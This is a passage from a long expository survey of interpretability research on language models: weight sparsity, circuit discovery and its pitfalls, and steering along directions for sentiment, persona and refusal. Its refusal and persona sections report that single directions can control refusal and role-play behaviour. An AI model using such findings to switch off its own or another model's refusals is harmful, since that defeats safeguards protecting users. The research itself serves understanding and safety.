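If the comparison is sound, a dense model spreads a simple computation over about 16 times as many connections as a sparse model of equal overall ability, though it may not use more cues. Part of the gap comes from how edges are counted. Nearly every weight in a dense model is nonzero, so every possible connection between the circuit's nodes counts as an edge. Ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model, even if only 15 of those edges are useful. Some of the other edges may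 be interference weights, which are side effects of storing many things in the same neurons. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short comment on this work, describes the absence of interference weights as a big advantage of weight-sparse models.

A dense model may also store one cue in many places. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a dense one, and trained "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In the sparse model, a single channel recorded whether the quotation mark was single or double. When they changed this channel and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The translated change can be spread over many of the dense model's activations even though it concerns only one fact about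 the text. So the 16-fold gap is good evidence that dense models spread computations over many weights, but weak evidence that they use more cues.

### Explaining one weight at a time

If a dense model's weights each take part in many computations, it should be hard to describe what any one of them is for. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests this with an automated procedure that zeroes one weight, records where the model's predictions change most, and uses a language model to write a short rule describing those places. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75 percent of the weight's effect on the loss, restoring it everywhere else recovers no more than 25 percent, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens. One weight in the Python model passed easily with the rule that the current word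 is "import" or "from".

The table gives the share of nonzero weights in MLP layers with a rule that passed on new text.

| Model | One new sample of text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the most informative, because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity made weights about six times as likely to have a reliable explanation. About 85 to 90 percent of the sparse models' nonzero weights still had none, but about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects did have one. Some of the unexplained weights may have a simple role that the procedure missed, because its rules can refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning. The rules also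 describe when a weight matters, not what it does.

One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The procedure produced a separate rule for each weight, some for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. The neuron adds up all nine inputs, but a number can't have different lengths at once, so presumably only some of the weights matter on any one token.

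## How small are the circuits behind a behaviour, and can they be trusted?

Gao and colleagues trained unusual models to get circuits small enough to read. Most circuit research is on ordinary dense models, where some reported circuits are also very small. Arora and colleagues identified about 200 neurons for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's neurons. What such a number means depends on how the researchers searched for the circuit and what they required it to do.

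### From a pair of sentences to a list of neurons

A search for a circuit usually starts from two inputs that differ in one respect. After "The parents", a model should score "are" higher than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. The quantity to explain is the lead m, the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one.

Activation patching measures how much each unit contributes to the lead. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs:

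1. Clean run: run the model on "The parents" and save every activation.
2. Corrupt run: do the same with "The parent".
3. Patched run: repeat one of these runs, but give one unit the activation it had in the other.

Putting a unit's corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the unit is necessary for the lead, and the reverse swap, clean into corrupt, tests whether the unit is enough to restore it.

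Patching takes a separate run for every unit, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons. Researchers therefore estimate all the effects at once from gradients. The gradient ∂m/∂v is the rate at which the lead changes as activation v changes, and a single backward pass through the network gives this rate for every unit. Multiplying it by the difference in activation between the two inputs, x and x′, gives the unit's attribution score:

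score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

If a neuron's activation is 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and the lead rises by 0.4 per unit of activation, the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The estimate is poor if the rate changes a lot between 1 and 3. The integrated gradients method reduces this error by averaging the rate at several points between the two activations.

The researchers then rank the units by score, keep those above a cut-off and ablate the rest. Two measures compare the resulting circuit C with the full model M and with ∅, the model with every unit ablated:

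Faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness(C) = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here M∖C is everything outside the circuit, and each m is an average over many examples. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the lead is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95, and if the rest of the model alone gives 0.2, the circuit's completeness is 0.05. Measuring completeness helps detect components outside the circuit that can do the same job. If another part of the network could produce the whole lead by itself, ablating the circuit would leave the lead at 4, and completeness would be 1.

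### Hand-found circuits, automated searches and attribution graphs

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published what has become the most studied circuit in a language model. It performs a task called indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should predict "Mary". They found the circuit by hand, patching one component after another and tracing the effects back from the output. Other researchers used the same method to find circuits for copying repeated text and comparing numbers.

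Similar attempts predate circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions work from the 1990s that grouped a recurrent network's hidden activity into a few states and described its decisions as transitions between them.

Hand searches are slow, so researchers automated them. ACDC, from 2023, works backwards from the output and removes each connection if doing so hardly changes the result. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to score all the connections at once. Other methods train a mask that selects which connections to keep.

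Early methods worked with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, because most researchers thought single neurons were too muddled to interpret. To get finer units, some researchers used the features of sparse autoencoders, and others trained transcoders, which imitate an MLP block with a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used transcoders that span several layers to draw attribution graphs, which trace a particular output back through features to the words of the prompt. Arora and colleagues point out that learned features only approximate the original model. The part they miss goes into error terms that nobody can interpret.

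### About 200 neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues tested whether plain neurons could do as well. They used four sentence patterns, from simple ones like "The parents" to ones where another noun separates the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, they computed attribution scores on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuits on 40 others, replacing ablated units with their average activations.

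One of two changes that made the circuits small was to measure the neurons' activations before the MLP block's last weight matrix mixes them together. Earlier studies had measured the block's output, after that matrix. The change gave circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes meaningful quantities more likely to line up with single neurons. The last matrix then spreads each neuron's effect over all 4,096 numbers in the block's output.

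The other change was to replace integrated gradients with RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by whatever fixed number gives the right result on the current input. In gated neurons, two factors multiply each other, and a plain gradient would count their product twice. If the factors are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but the two scores are 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12. RelP halves both scores. It needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in this study. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and sparse autoencoder features no longer had an advantage. Arora and colleagues also found that neuron activations gave much smaller circuits than block outputs in two Gemma 2 models.

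The count refers to neurons at particular positions in the sentence, so a neuron that matters at two words counts twice. Reaching a faithfulness of 80 percent took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, or roughly 100 per neuron.

The verb form doesn't depend on a single neuron either. For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the five largest neuron scores from integrated gradients at the word before the verb were 0.516, 0.357, 0.268, 0.254 and 0.252. These scores overlap somewhat, because neurons in one layer can act through neurons in the next. Still, the second and third add up to 0.625, so they could outweigh the first if they opposed it, and the neurons in this small circuit seem to compensate for one another.

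The same paper traces a reasoning task. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 percent of the total for the five most likely next tokens, apart from 12 neurons they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those Anthropic had found by using learned features in a different model.

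They then steered the model by multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor. This changed the top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fitted the groups' descriptions. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named another state's capital. For most of the full set of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

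### What a contrast leaves out

A whole prediction seems to need far more neurons than this, from 14,000 to 286,000 in inneratom-ai's count for the Gemma 3 models. The two results are compatible because the verb circuit only has to explain why the model prefers "are" to "is", given everything else about the sentence.

This comparison leaves out most of what the model does to predict the next token. Llama 3.1 chooses among about 128,000 tokens, and many neurons presumably help it recognise that the text is English and that a verb should come next. These neurons raise the scores of "is" and "are" about equally, so their effects cancel when we subtract one score from the other. When researchers ablate them, they set each neuron to its average activation, which preserves this information because every example is in English and has a verb coming next. A circuit for the contrast therefore doesn't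 need to include these neurons.

Contrasting inputs that differ in only one cue also hides the competing cues they share. A neuron that responds only to "cars" has the same activation after "The secretary near the cars" as after "The secretaries near the cars", so its attribution score is zero even if it pushes the model towards a plural verb in both. The circuit will leave this neuron out, although its weak effect may be enough to change the verb when the other cues are more evenly balanced. Averaging makes the omission harder to notice, because the circuit's lead can be too large on some sentences and too small on others even when the mean is right.

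Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, directly tested how much a circuit's size depends on the goal set for it. They learned masks for GPT-2 with two goals, one to choose the right answer in the task and the other to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The second goal took about 1.6 times as many connections as the first for the task with John and Mary, and twice as many for a task about Python documentation. The gap would probably be larger with more varied prompts, because both goals used the same narrow set.

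The small verb circuit is therefore good evidence about what shifts the model's choice between two words when one thing changes, but weak evidence that the choice depends on only one thing.

### How the count depends on the method

The values that replace the ablated parts can matter more than the goal. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on the John and Mary task with the same cut-off but two kinds of replacement value. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 possible connections between its components.

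| Search in GPT-2 | Choice that varied | Average connections kept |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC, John and Mary | Replace with values from another prompt | 353 |
| ACDC, John and Mary | Replace with zeros | 2,195 |
| Learned mask, John and Mary | Choose the right name | 320 |
| Learned mask, John and Mary | Match all probabilities | 499 |
| Learned mask, Python documentation | Choose the right word | 1,749 |
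| Learned mask, Python documentation | Match all probabilities | 3,428 |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* why there may be no correct choice of replacement values. They examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of the transformer's connections carries only the positions of the characters. These are the same in every input, so replacing them with values from another input changes nothing, while replacing them with zeros breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task, and the choice of ablation implicitly decides that.

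The same problem affects the hand-found circuit in GPT-2. Kevin Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovers 87 percent of the full model's lead. Miller and colleagues varied details of the test, such as whether to ablate units or connections, and got scores from below 0 to above 100 percent. A score above 100 percent means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the parts left out reduce that name's lead on balance. If the circuit contributes 6 and the rest of the network −2, the full lead is 4 and the circuit scores 150 percent. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the average hides many prompts on which the circuit does not match the model.

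Narrow datasets make circuits smaller, because anything that stays constant across the examples is preserved in the average activations. If every sentence had a plural subject, the averages would already encode "plural", and an empty circuit would choose the right verb. Pooling examples can also hide differences in how the model handles them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to the usual procedure, which averages scores over a dataset and returns one circuit.

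A circuit's size and measured effect also depend on the cut-off for including neurons. Li and Subramani built circuits from the neurons that ranked in the top 10 percent for at least half of a task's examples. Ablating such a circuit typically reduced accuracy by about 51 points more than ablating a random set of the same size. When they required a neuron to rank that highly in 85 percent of the examples, the circuits were almost empty and the effect fell to between 5 and 19 points. The choice of attribution method mattered as well. Of the neurons selected for the same task by at least one of their two methods, only 16 percent were selected by both.

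Finally, a circuit's size depends on what counts as a unit, as the 100-fold difference between MLP activations and outputs shows. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a dense weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones and uses the numbers passed between them as units. In models with up to 27 billion parameters, these units usually needed fewer connections than transcoder features to do equally well on new examples. The network's behaviour was nearly the same in each case, so these counts partly measure how economical the description is. The method also ranks units by positive scores, so a unit that counts against the right answer is unlikely to enter the circuit.

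### Many circuits for one task

If a behaviour had one small mechanism, different searches should find it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each circuit could be described as a series of logical steps in 536 ways on average. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation. Networks trained on several functions had fewer explanations, so the problem may be less severe in models that have a lot to learn. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000.

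Chen and colleagues got a similar result in GPT-2 when they searched for a circuit for the John and Mary task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each chose the right name every time with everything else set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of all the connections that appeared in either one.

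Simple addition can produce this result. Suppose ten connections each add 1 to the right name's lead, and a lead of 5 is enough to pass the test. Any five of the ten are enough, so there are 252 five-connection circuits that pass, and some pairs of them share no connections. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this, using the same kind of counting as the strong lottery ticket theorems. The full model in the example adds up all ten contributions, so the smallest passing circuit shows how few connections are enough, but the model's decision may depend on many more.

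The two GPT-2 circuits share 96 connections, however, so they are not independent backups. Removing the first circuit left the rest of the second in place, but the model was then right only 46 percent of the time. Either the shared connections matter a great deal, or the remaining connections worked against the right answer. The shared connections probably do matter. Only 11 connections were common to all 20 circuits found with the penalty, but 11 shared connections were enough by themselves for over 90 percent accuracy.

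Chen and colleagues reduced these to three connections, which run from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. With everything else set to zero, the model chose the right name 86.7 percent of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. Testing the connections one at a time would therefore have made all three look irrelevant. When the researchers excluded these connections from the search, they found no good circuit for the whole task, but they did find good ones when they split the prompts by the order of the names. Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no single essential mechanism. Their results support the weaker claim that many sets of connections are sufficient, but the model may still rely on a core set when it has to handle both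 orders.

Bayat Makou and colleagues give a more reassuring explanation of why circuits differ. They studied how models continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. They extracted 75 circuits from five small models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, so the circuits were less specialised than they looked. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of a circuit's performance. A smaller study of verb agreement found the same pattern. Much of the variation seems to arise because the search has to choose between nearly interchangeable connections. Repeating the search and keeping only the connections that recur removes a lot of this variation.

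That study also found that many evaluations are too lenient because they keep every outgoing connection of each selected unit, including ones the search rejected. Keeping only the selected connections lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because they had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. In one demonstration, a simple classifier used the activations of a random network to predict, better than chance, whether a film review was positive. A random network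 still passes on information about the words in its input, so the classifier's success shows only that this information is present in the activations.

Sparse autoencoders can mislead in the same way. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, automatically generated descriptions predicted where features were active about as well in the random copies as in the trained models. But features in the random copies mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the trained models became more abstract in later layers. A circuit made of features with sensible labels may therefore reveal little about what the network learned, unless the labels describe something that a random network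 could not pick out.

Searching for a mask can also create the computation it is supposed to find, as happens with supermasks. Suppose one connection in a trained network adds 4 to the score of an answer and another subtracts 4. The two cancel, so the full network has no preference for that answer. A search that deletes the second connection leaves a circuit that strongly prefers it, even though every part of that circuit was in the original model. With 32,500 connections to keep or delete, a search has many such opportunities. This is probably how Drori's searches found circuits for answers that the full model did not give.

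Attribution scores are less prone to this problem. They measure each unit's effect while the rest of the network is running, and the researcher then chooses only a cut-off rather than thousands of separate deletions. This is one reason to trust the verb circuit more than a learned mask of similar size, although a circuit chosen by ranking units can still omit those that oppose the answer.

### Which circuits pass stricter tests

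Defenders of circuits can answer many of these objections with stricter experiments. One is to compare the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating the same number of random units of the same type. Li and Subramani did this for six tasks, using 200 examples that were not used to find the circuits. Circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks clearly mattered for every task except Boolean logic, but they were not specific to their tasks. With one of the two attribution methods, ablating a task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage than ablating another task's. Neuron circuits were much more specific, since ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's. However, the neuron circuits for Boolean logic and for the John and Mary task mattered little even for their own tasks.

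*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compared six published circuits with random ones. Its criteria include minimality, which means that no connection in the circuit is superfluous, and independence, which means that the rest of the network retains none of the model's ability at the task. A circuit for copying repeated text met both criteria, while one for Python documentation met only minimality. Good average performance is much easier to achieve. The GPT-2 circuit for John and Mary performs well on average, but Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that it fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

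The verb circuit does fairly well by these standards. It is nearly sufficient and nearly complete on sentences that Arora and colleagues did not use to find it, but these follow the same four patterns as the original sentences, so this is only a mild test of whether the circuit generalises. On a public benchmark that uses larger components, their attribution method had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for a random ranking. A comparison with a randomised copy of Llama would strengthen the case, and it need not take much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 random draws are enough to show, at the usual 5 percent level, that a result is unlikely to be due to chance.

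Steering tests whether researchers understand a circuit well enough to predict what happens when they change it. The state-capital circuit passes this test for most of its groups, which is better evidence than plausible labels alone. But being able to steer a model through a circuit doesn't prove that the model normally uses it. Méloux and colleagues mention a debate about interventions that may activate dormant pathways, which do nothing in ordinary operation. The size of the change matters. Arora and colleagues scaled the layer-23 neuron by factors between 0 and 2, which may often keep it within its normal range. For the groups, they chose factors from −4 to 4, and a neuron at −4 times its usual activation may send later layers a signal they never received in training.

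## What does it show when one direction controls a behaviour?

Arora and colleagues steered Llama by scaling groups of neurons. Other researchers instead add one fixed vector to the residual stream, without choosing any neurons. Depending on the vector, the model becomes more cheerful, ruder or more willing to play a character. When adding a vector along one direction is enough to change a behaviour, the behaviour may depend on very little in the layers after the addition, but the experiment gives almost no evidence about how much the model took into account before that point.

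### Finding a direction for sentiment

The simplest way to find a direction is called difference of means, and it needs only two sets of texts. For sentiment, a researcher runs positive and negative texts through the model, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts:

r = (average activation on positive texts) − (average activation on negative texts)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. After rescaling r to length 1, the researcher can measure any new activation x along it:

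r · x = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ

The result is a single number, called the reading. If the method has worked, the reading is high for positive text and low for negative text.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used the difference of means and four other methods to find a sentiment direction in small language models. They took the activations at 55 adjectives, such as "superb" and "dreadful", in invented film reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it". In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference of means had a cosine of 0.83 to 0.99 with the directions from the other methods, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. On ordinary web text, among the words with the most extreme readings along the direction, the sign of the reading matched GPT-4's judgement of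 the word 80 percent of the time.

The reading changes with context across the layers. In "You never fail", "fail" starts with a negative reading and ends with a positive one. The difference-of-means reading changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 89 percent of 27 such negations.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) applied the same method to true and false statements and found evidence that sufficiently large models represent truth along a direction.

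### Changing the reading

An accurate reading along a direction doesn't prove that the model uses that information, since even a random network passes on information about its input. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change an activation along the direction and leave the rest unchanged. If r is the unit vector in that direction and the reading is 3, adding 2r raises the reading to 5, and subtracting 3r lowers it to 0.

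Tigges, Hollinsworth and their colleagues swapped the readings of positive and negative reviews in a single layer of Pythia-1.4b and counted how often the model's answer reversed. They also tested a direction they had trained to make such swaps as effective as possible on the invented reviews.

| Direction | Answers reversed, invented reviews | Answers reversed, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 82% | 17% |
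| Trained for the purpose | 100% | 54% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

The simple direction had much less control over real reviews than over invented ones, and even the trained direction reversed only about half of the real cases. Two or three directions trained together did slightly worse on real reviews than the single trained direction, so adding one or two directions with this method did not recover the missing influence.

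Removing the direction at every layer and every word has a larger effect. On real reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, removing the trained direction lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model lost 76 percent of its advantage over guessing. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1 percent. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the total drop. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must use it to store a summary of the words before it.

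Models differ in how much they depend on a sentiment direction. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, derived one from about 450 paragraphs about nine emotional states. Removing it lowered accuracy on film reviews from 88 to 50 percent, the level of guessing, in Qwen3-8B, but only from 88 to 82 percent in Llama 3 8B. Most of Llama's ability to judge sentiment therefore didn't depend on this direction. Adding the direction steered the text that Llama and Mistral models wrote but didn't steer Qwen and Gemma models, so a model can depend on a direction that doesn't steer it.

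### Directions for character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates a chat model's usual character, the helpful assistant, from other characters. They told three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, including a ghost, a bard and a consultant. For each role, they collected 1,200 answers and averaged the activations over the answers that were in character. Their direction is the average for the model's normal answers minus the average over the roles.

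Steering along the direction changed how readily the models took on a role. When Lu and colleagues asked Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and give its name, it said it was Qwen. When they steered it away from the assistant end of the direction, it said it was Alex Carter, an experienced software developer. They also tried setting a minimum value along the direction and changing an activation only when it fell below that minimum. With the best settings they found, this reduced harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

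A model's position along this direction doesn't determine its whole character. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but a model that has just played a demon gives harmful answers more often. Accounting for 70 percent of the variation among the roles took between 4 and 19 directions.

Quite different vectors can also steer the same trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for four traits, including humour and impoliteness, at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B. The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22 percent of pretraining. Early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining.

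Successful steering is good evidence that a vector overlaps with something the model uses, but the overlap can be small. If later layers respond to r · x, where x is the activation and r is a unit vector, adding a vector v to x changes that value by r · v. Moving 10 units along r raises it by 10, and moving 33 units along a vector that has a cosine of 0.3 with r raises it by about the same amount. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many geometrically different vectors produce the same behaviour, and concluded that a steering effect alone can't establish which concept a vector represents.

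Even when one direction strongly controls a behaviour, other directions can also affect it. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), steering along one direction moved a model's probability of choosing a given task from about 5 to 95 percent, averaged over six characters. But in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested 35 emotion directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that many of them shifted its choices between activities. The "blissful" direction raised an activity's score by 212 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, and the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, a 212-point rise increases the probability of choosing an activity over an equally rated one from 50 to about 77 percent.

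### Refusal

The best-known example is refusal, when a chat model declines a request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that one direction controlled refusal in many chat models.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including responses to harmful requests, to incomplete questions and to requests for something the model can't do. Each kind had its own direction, and the cosine between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering towards any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every sort, including harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. The one for incomplete questions, for example, gave short expressions of confusion.

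Joad and colleagues explain this with features from sparse autoencoders. A core of features occurs in all 11 kinds of refusal, and a longer list of features occurs in only one or a few. Such a mixture could give the cosines they measured. If two directions each consist of the same core plus a part of their own, and these three parts are equally long and perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the directions is 0.5. Pushing the activation along either direction also moves it along the shared core, which makes refusal more likely.

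### One number from many contributions

None of these experiments shows that a model decides on one cue. The reading along a direction is a weighted sum of all the activation's coordinates. Unless the weights are extremely unequal, this is a compensatory rule, meaning that the other coordinates can outweigh any single one. In the sentiment directions, the weight was spread over many coordinates.

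Some vectors are concentrated in fewer coordinates. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) report that steering refusal kept most of its effect when they set 85 to 96 percent of the vector's entries to zero. But even a few coordinates can combine many cues, because every earlier component of the network can write to them.

The residual stream x is the sum of the vectors c₁ to cₘ that earlier components wrote to it, counting the token's initial embedding as one of them, so

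r · x = r · c₁ + r · c₂ + … + r · cₘ

The reading is therefore also the sum of what each component wrote along the direction. As an invented example, suppose a model is given this review: "Slow, with a weak ending, but the acting is superb and I would not hesitate to see it again." The direction has the entries 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the model classifies a review as positive if the reading is above 1.

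| Phrase the component responds to | Vector it writes | Contribution to the reading |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | (4, −2, 0, 0) | 3 |
| "not hesitate" | (0, −2, 2, 0) | 2 |
| "slow" | (−2, 0, 0, −2) | −2 |
| "weak ending" | (0, 2, −2, 2) | −1 |
| Total | (2, −2, 0, 0) | 2 |

The total of 2 is above the threshold, so the model classifies the review as positive. The weighted sum of the coordinates is also 2, since 0.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−2) = 2. The last two coordinates of the summed vector are zero only because the components' contributions to them cancel, so counting the active coordinates would understate how much contributed to the reading.

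If the reviewer had written "I would hesitate", the second contribution might be −2 instead of 2. The reading would then be 3 − 2 − 2 − 1 = −2, and the three weaker contributions would outweigh "superb". A researcher could also reverse the original decision by subtracting 2r, which lowers the reading to 0. That experiment would give the same result if four thousand components had produced the reading instead of four. Similarly, if a bank lends on a credit score alone, changing the score changes the decision but doesn't show how many facts went into the score.

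At a transformer's final step, a single direction always determines which of two possible next tokens scores higher, even if the network used thousands of cues. The difference between the two tokens' logits is the dot product of the last activation with a direction fixed for that pair, divided by the activation's overall size. A direction that controls a behaviour is more interesting when it lies in an earlier layer and works across many different texts.

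### What feeds a direction

The value along a direction can depend on one cue or many. In both the string and bracket circuits described by Gao and colleagues, one number determined the output. That number came from a single quotation mark in the string circuit and from all the earlier tokens in the bracket circuit.

The sentiment direction seems to have many sources. In GPT-2 small, Tigges, Hollinsworth and their colleagues found several neurons that write strongly along it and respond to specific combinations of words. One is active on "hesitate" after a negation, another on "but" after "not bad", and a third on phrases like "on the other hand" after something negative. Such neurons could correct the reading when a word's usual sentiment is misleading in its context. These few examples don't establish how many neurons contribute to a typical reading.

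*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives more exact figures for a different direction, in the model Qwen3-4B. The model is given example sentences with invented labels and has to label a new sentence. It mostly uses the examples only if some label has appeared more than once, and a single direction carries this information. The reading along that direction is about +18 when labels repeat and −21 when they are all different, and its sign was right on every new prompt tested. Sixteen attention heads in early layers detect repeated tokens. Ablating all of them reduced the reading from 18.3 to −0.3, about half the distance to −21. The source of the other half is unknown. So even a reading that works almost like a switch can have many inputs.

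The same paper divides the right label's lead in the model's final output into contributions. With 12 examples, the lead averaged 0.68. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66, attention in the nine layers before them contributed 0.14, and the late MLP blocks contributed −0.11. When the new sentence changed class, 14 heads accounted for half of the change in the lead, and 46 accounted for 80 percent. Another 24 heads worked against the right label, and disabling them together raised its lead by 1.39.

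Many components also contribute to refusal directions. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found that 28 to 48 percent of the earlier attention and MLP blocks in four models were enough for most of the steering effect. These 10 to 13 blocks supplied only 50 to 63 percent of the direction itself, and the rest came from many small contributions by other blocks. In one model, two of the selected MLP blocks wrote against the direction. Each MLP block has thousands of neurons, so even 10 blocks could respond to a very large number of cues.

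Later components can erase what earlier ones wrote, which limits what adding up contributions can show. *Through the Looking Glass* cites a four-layer transformer in which later components removed about 90 percent of one attention head's output. The sum is still exact, but a large positive contribution and the large negative one that cancels it may reflect a single cue that the model wrote and then deleted. The number of contributions to a reading is therefore only a rough guide to the number of cues.

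### What becomes simpler afterwards

If changing an activation's value along one direction changes a behaviour, and changing it along random directions does not, that is good evidence that the decision passes through a bottleneck. A defender of frugality can argue that this simplifies everything after the bottleneck, however many cues came before it, because the later layers use the value as a single cue. If no other route carries the same information, anyone who knows the value can predict the behaviour without knowing what produced that value.

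The floor that Lu and colleagues set under their reading works without a list of the many things that can push a model out of its usual character. These include a user's emotional disclosures, requests for a particular literary voice and persistent questions about the model's own nature. The alternative would be to track the content of the messages, but a numerical summary of the user's latest message explained only 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the reading.

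Changing a model's activations along one direction can still cause a lot of computation in later layers. Cheng and colleagues traced the effect of steering refusal through the layers after the intervention. In three models, about 10 percent of the connections between components in these layers were enough to recover 85 percent of the effect. That was 900 connections in the smallest model and 16,100 in the largest.

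The reply also assumes that the narrow point carries nearly all the relevant information. Researchers can test this by comparing a change along one direction with a change along all of them. In GPT-2 small, Tigges, Hollinsworth and their colleagues studied a circuit of nine attention heads that classifies the sentiment of the invented film reviews, and replaced its values with those from a review with the opposite sentiment. Replacing the values along every direction reversed the answer in 97 percent of cases, but replacing them along the sentiment direction alone reversed it in only 58 percent. About 40 percent of the reversals therefore needed information from outside that direction, even though the reviews were short and simple and differed only in sentiment.

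## Do decisions still rest on many weak contributions?

In the film reviews, one direction accounted for much, but not all, of the decision. Two 2024 studies used tasks with a definite right answer, recalling a fact and doing a sum, and tried to list everything that raised that answer's score. Both lists were long, and most of the items could not have produced the answer alone.

### Four mechanisms behind one fact

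In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) tested the model Pythia-2.8b on 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The prompts covered ten relations, including athletes' sports, countries' capitals and professors' universities.

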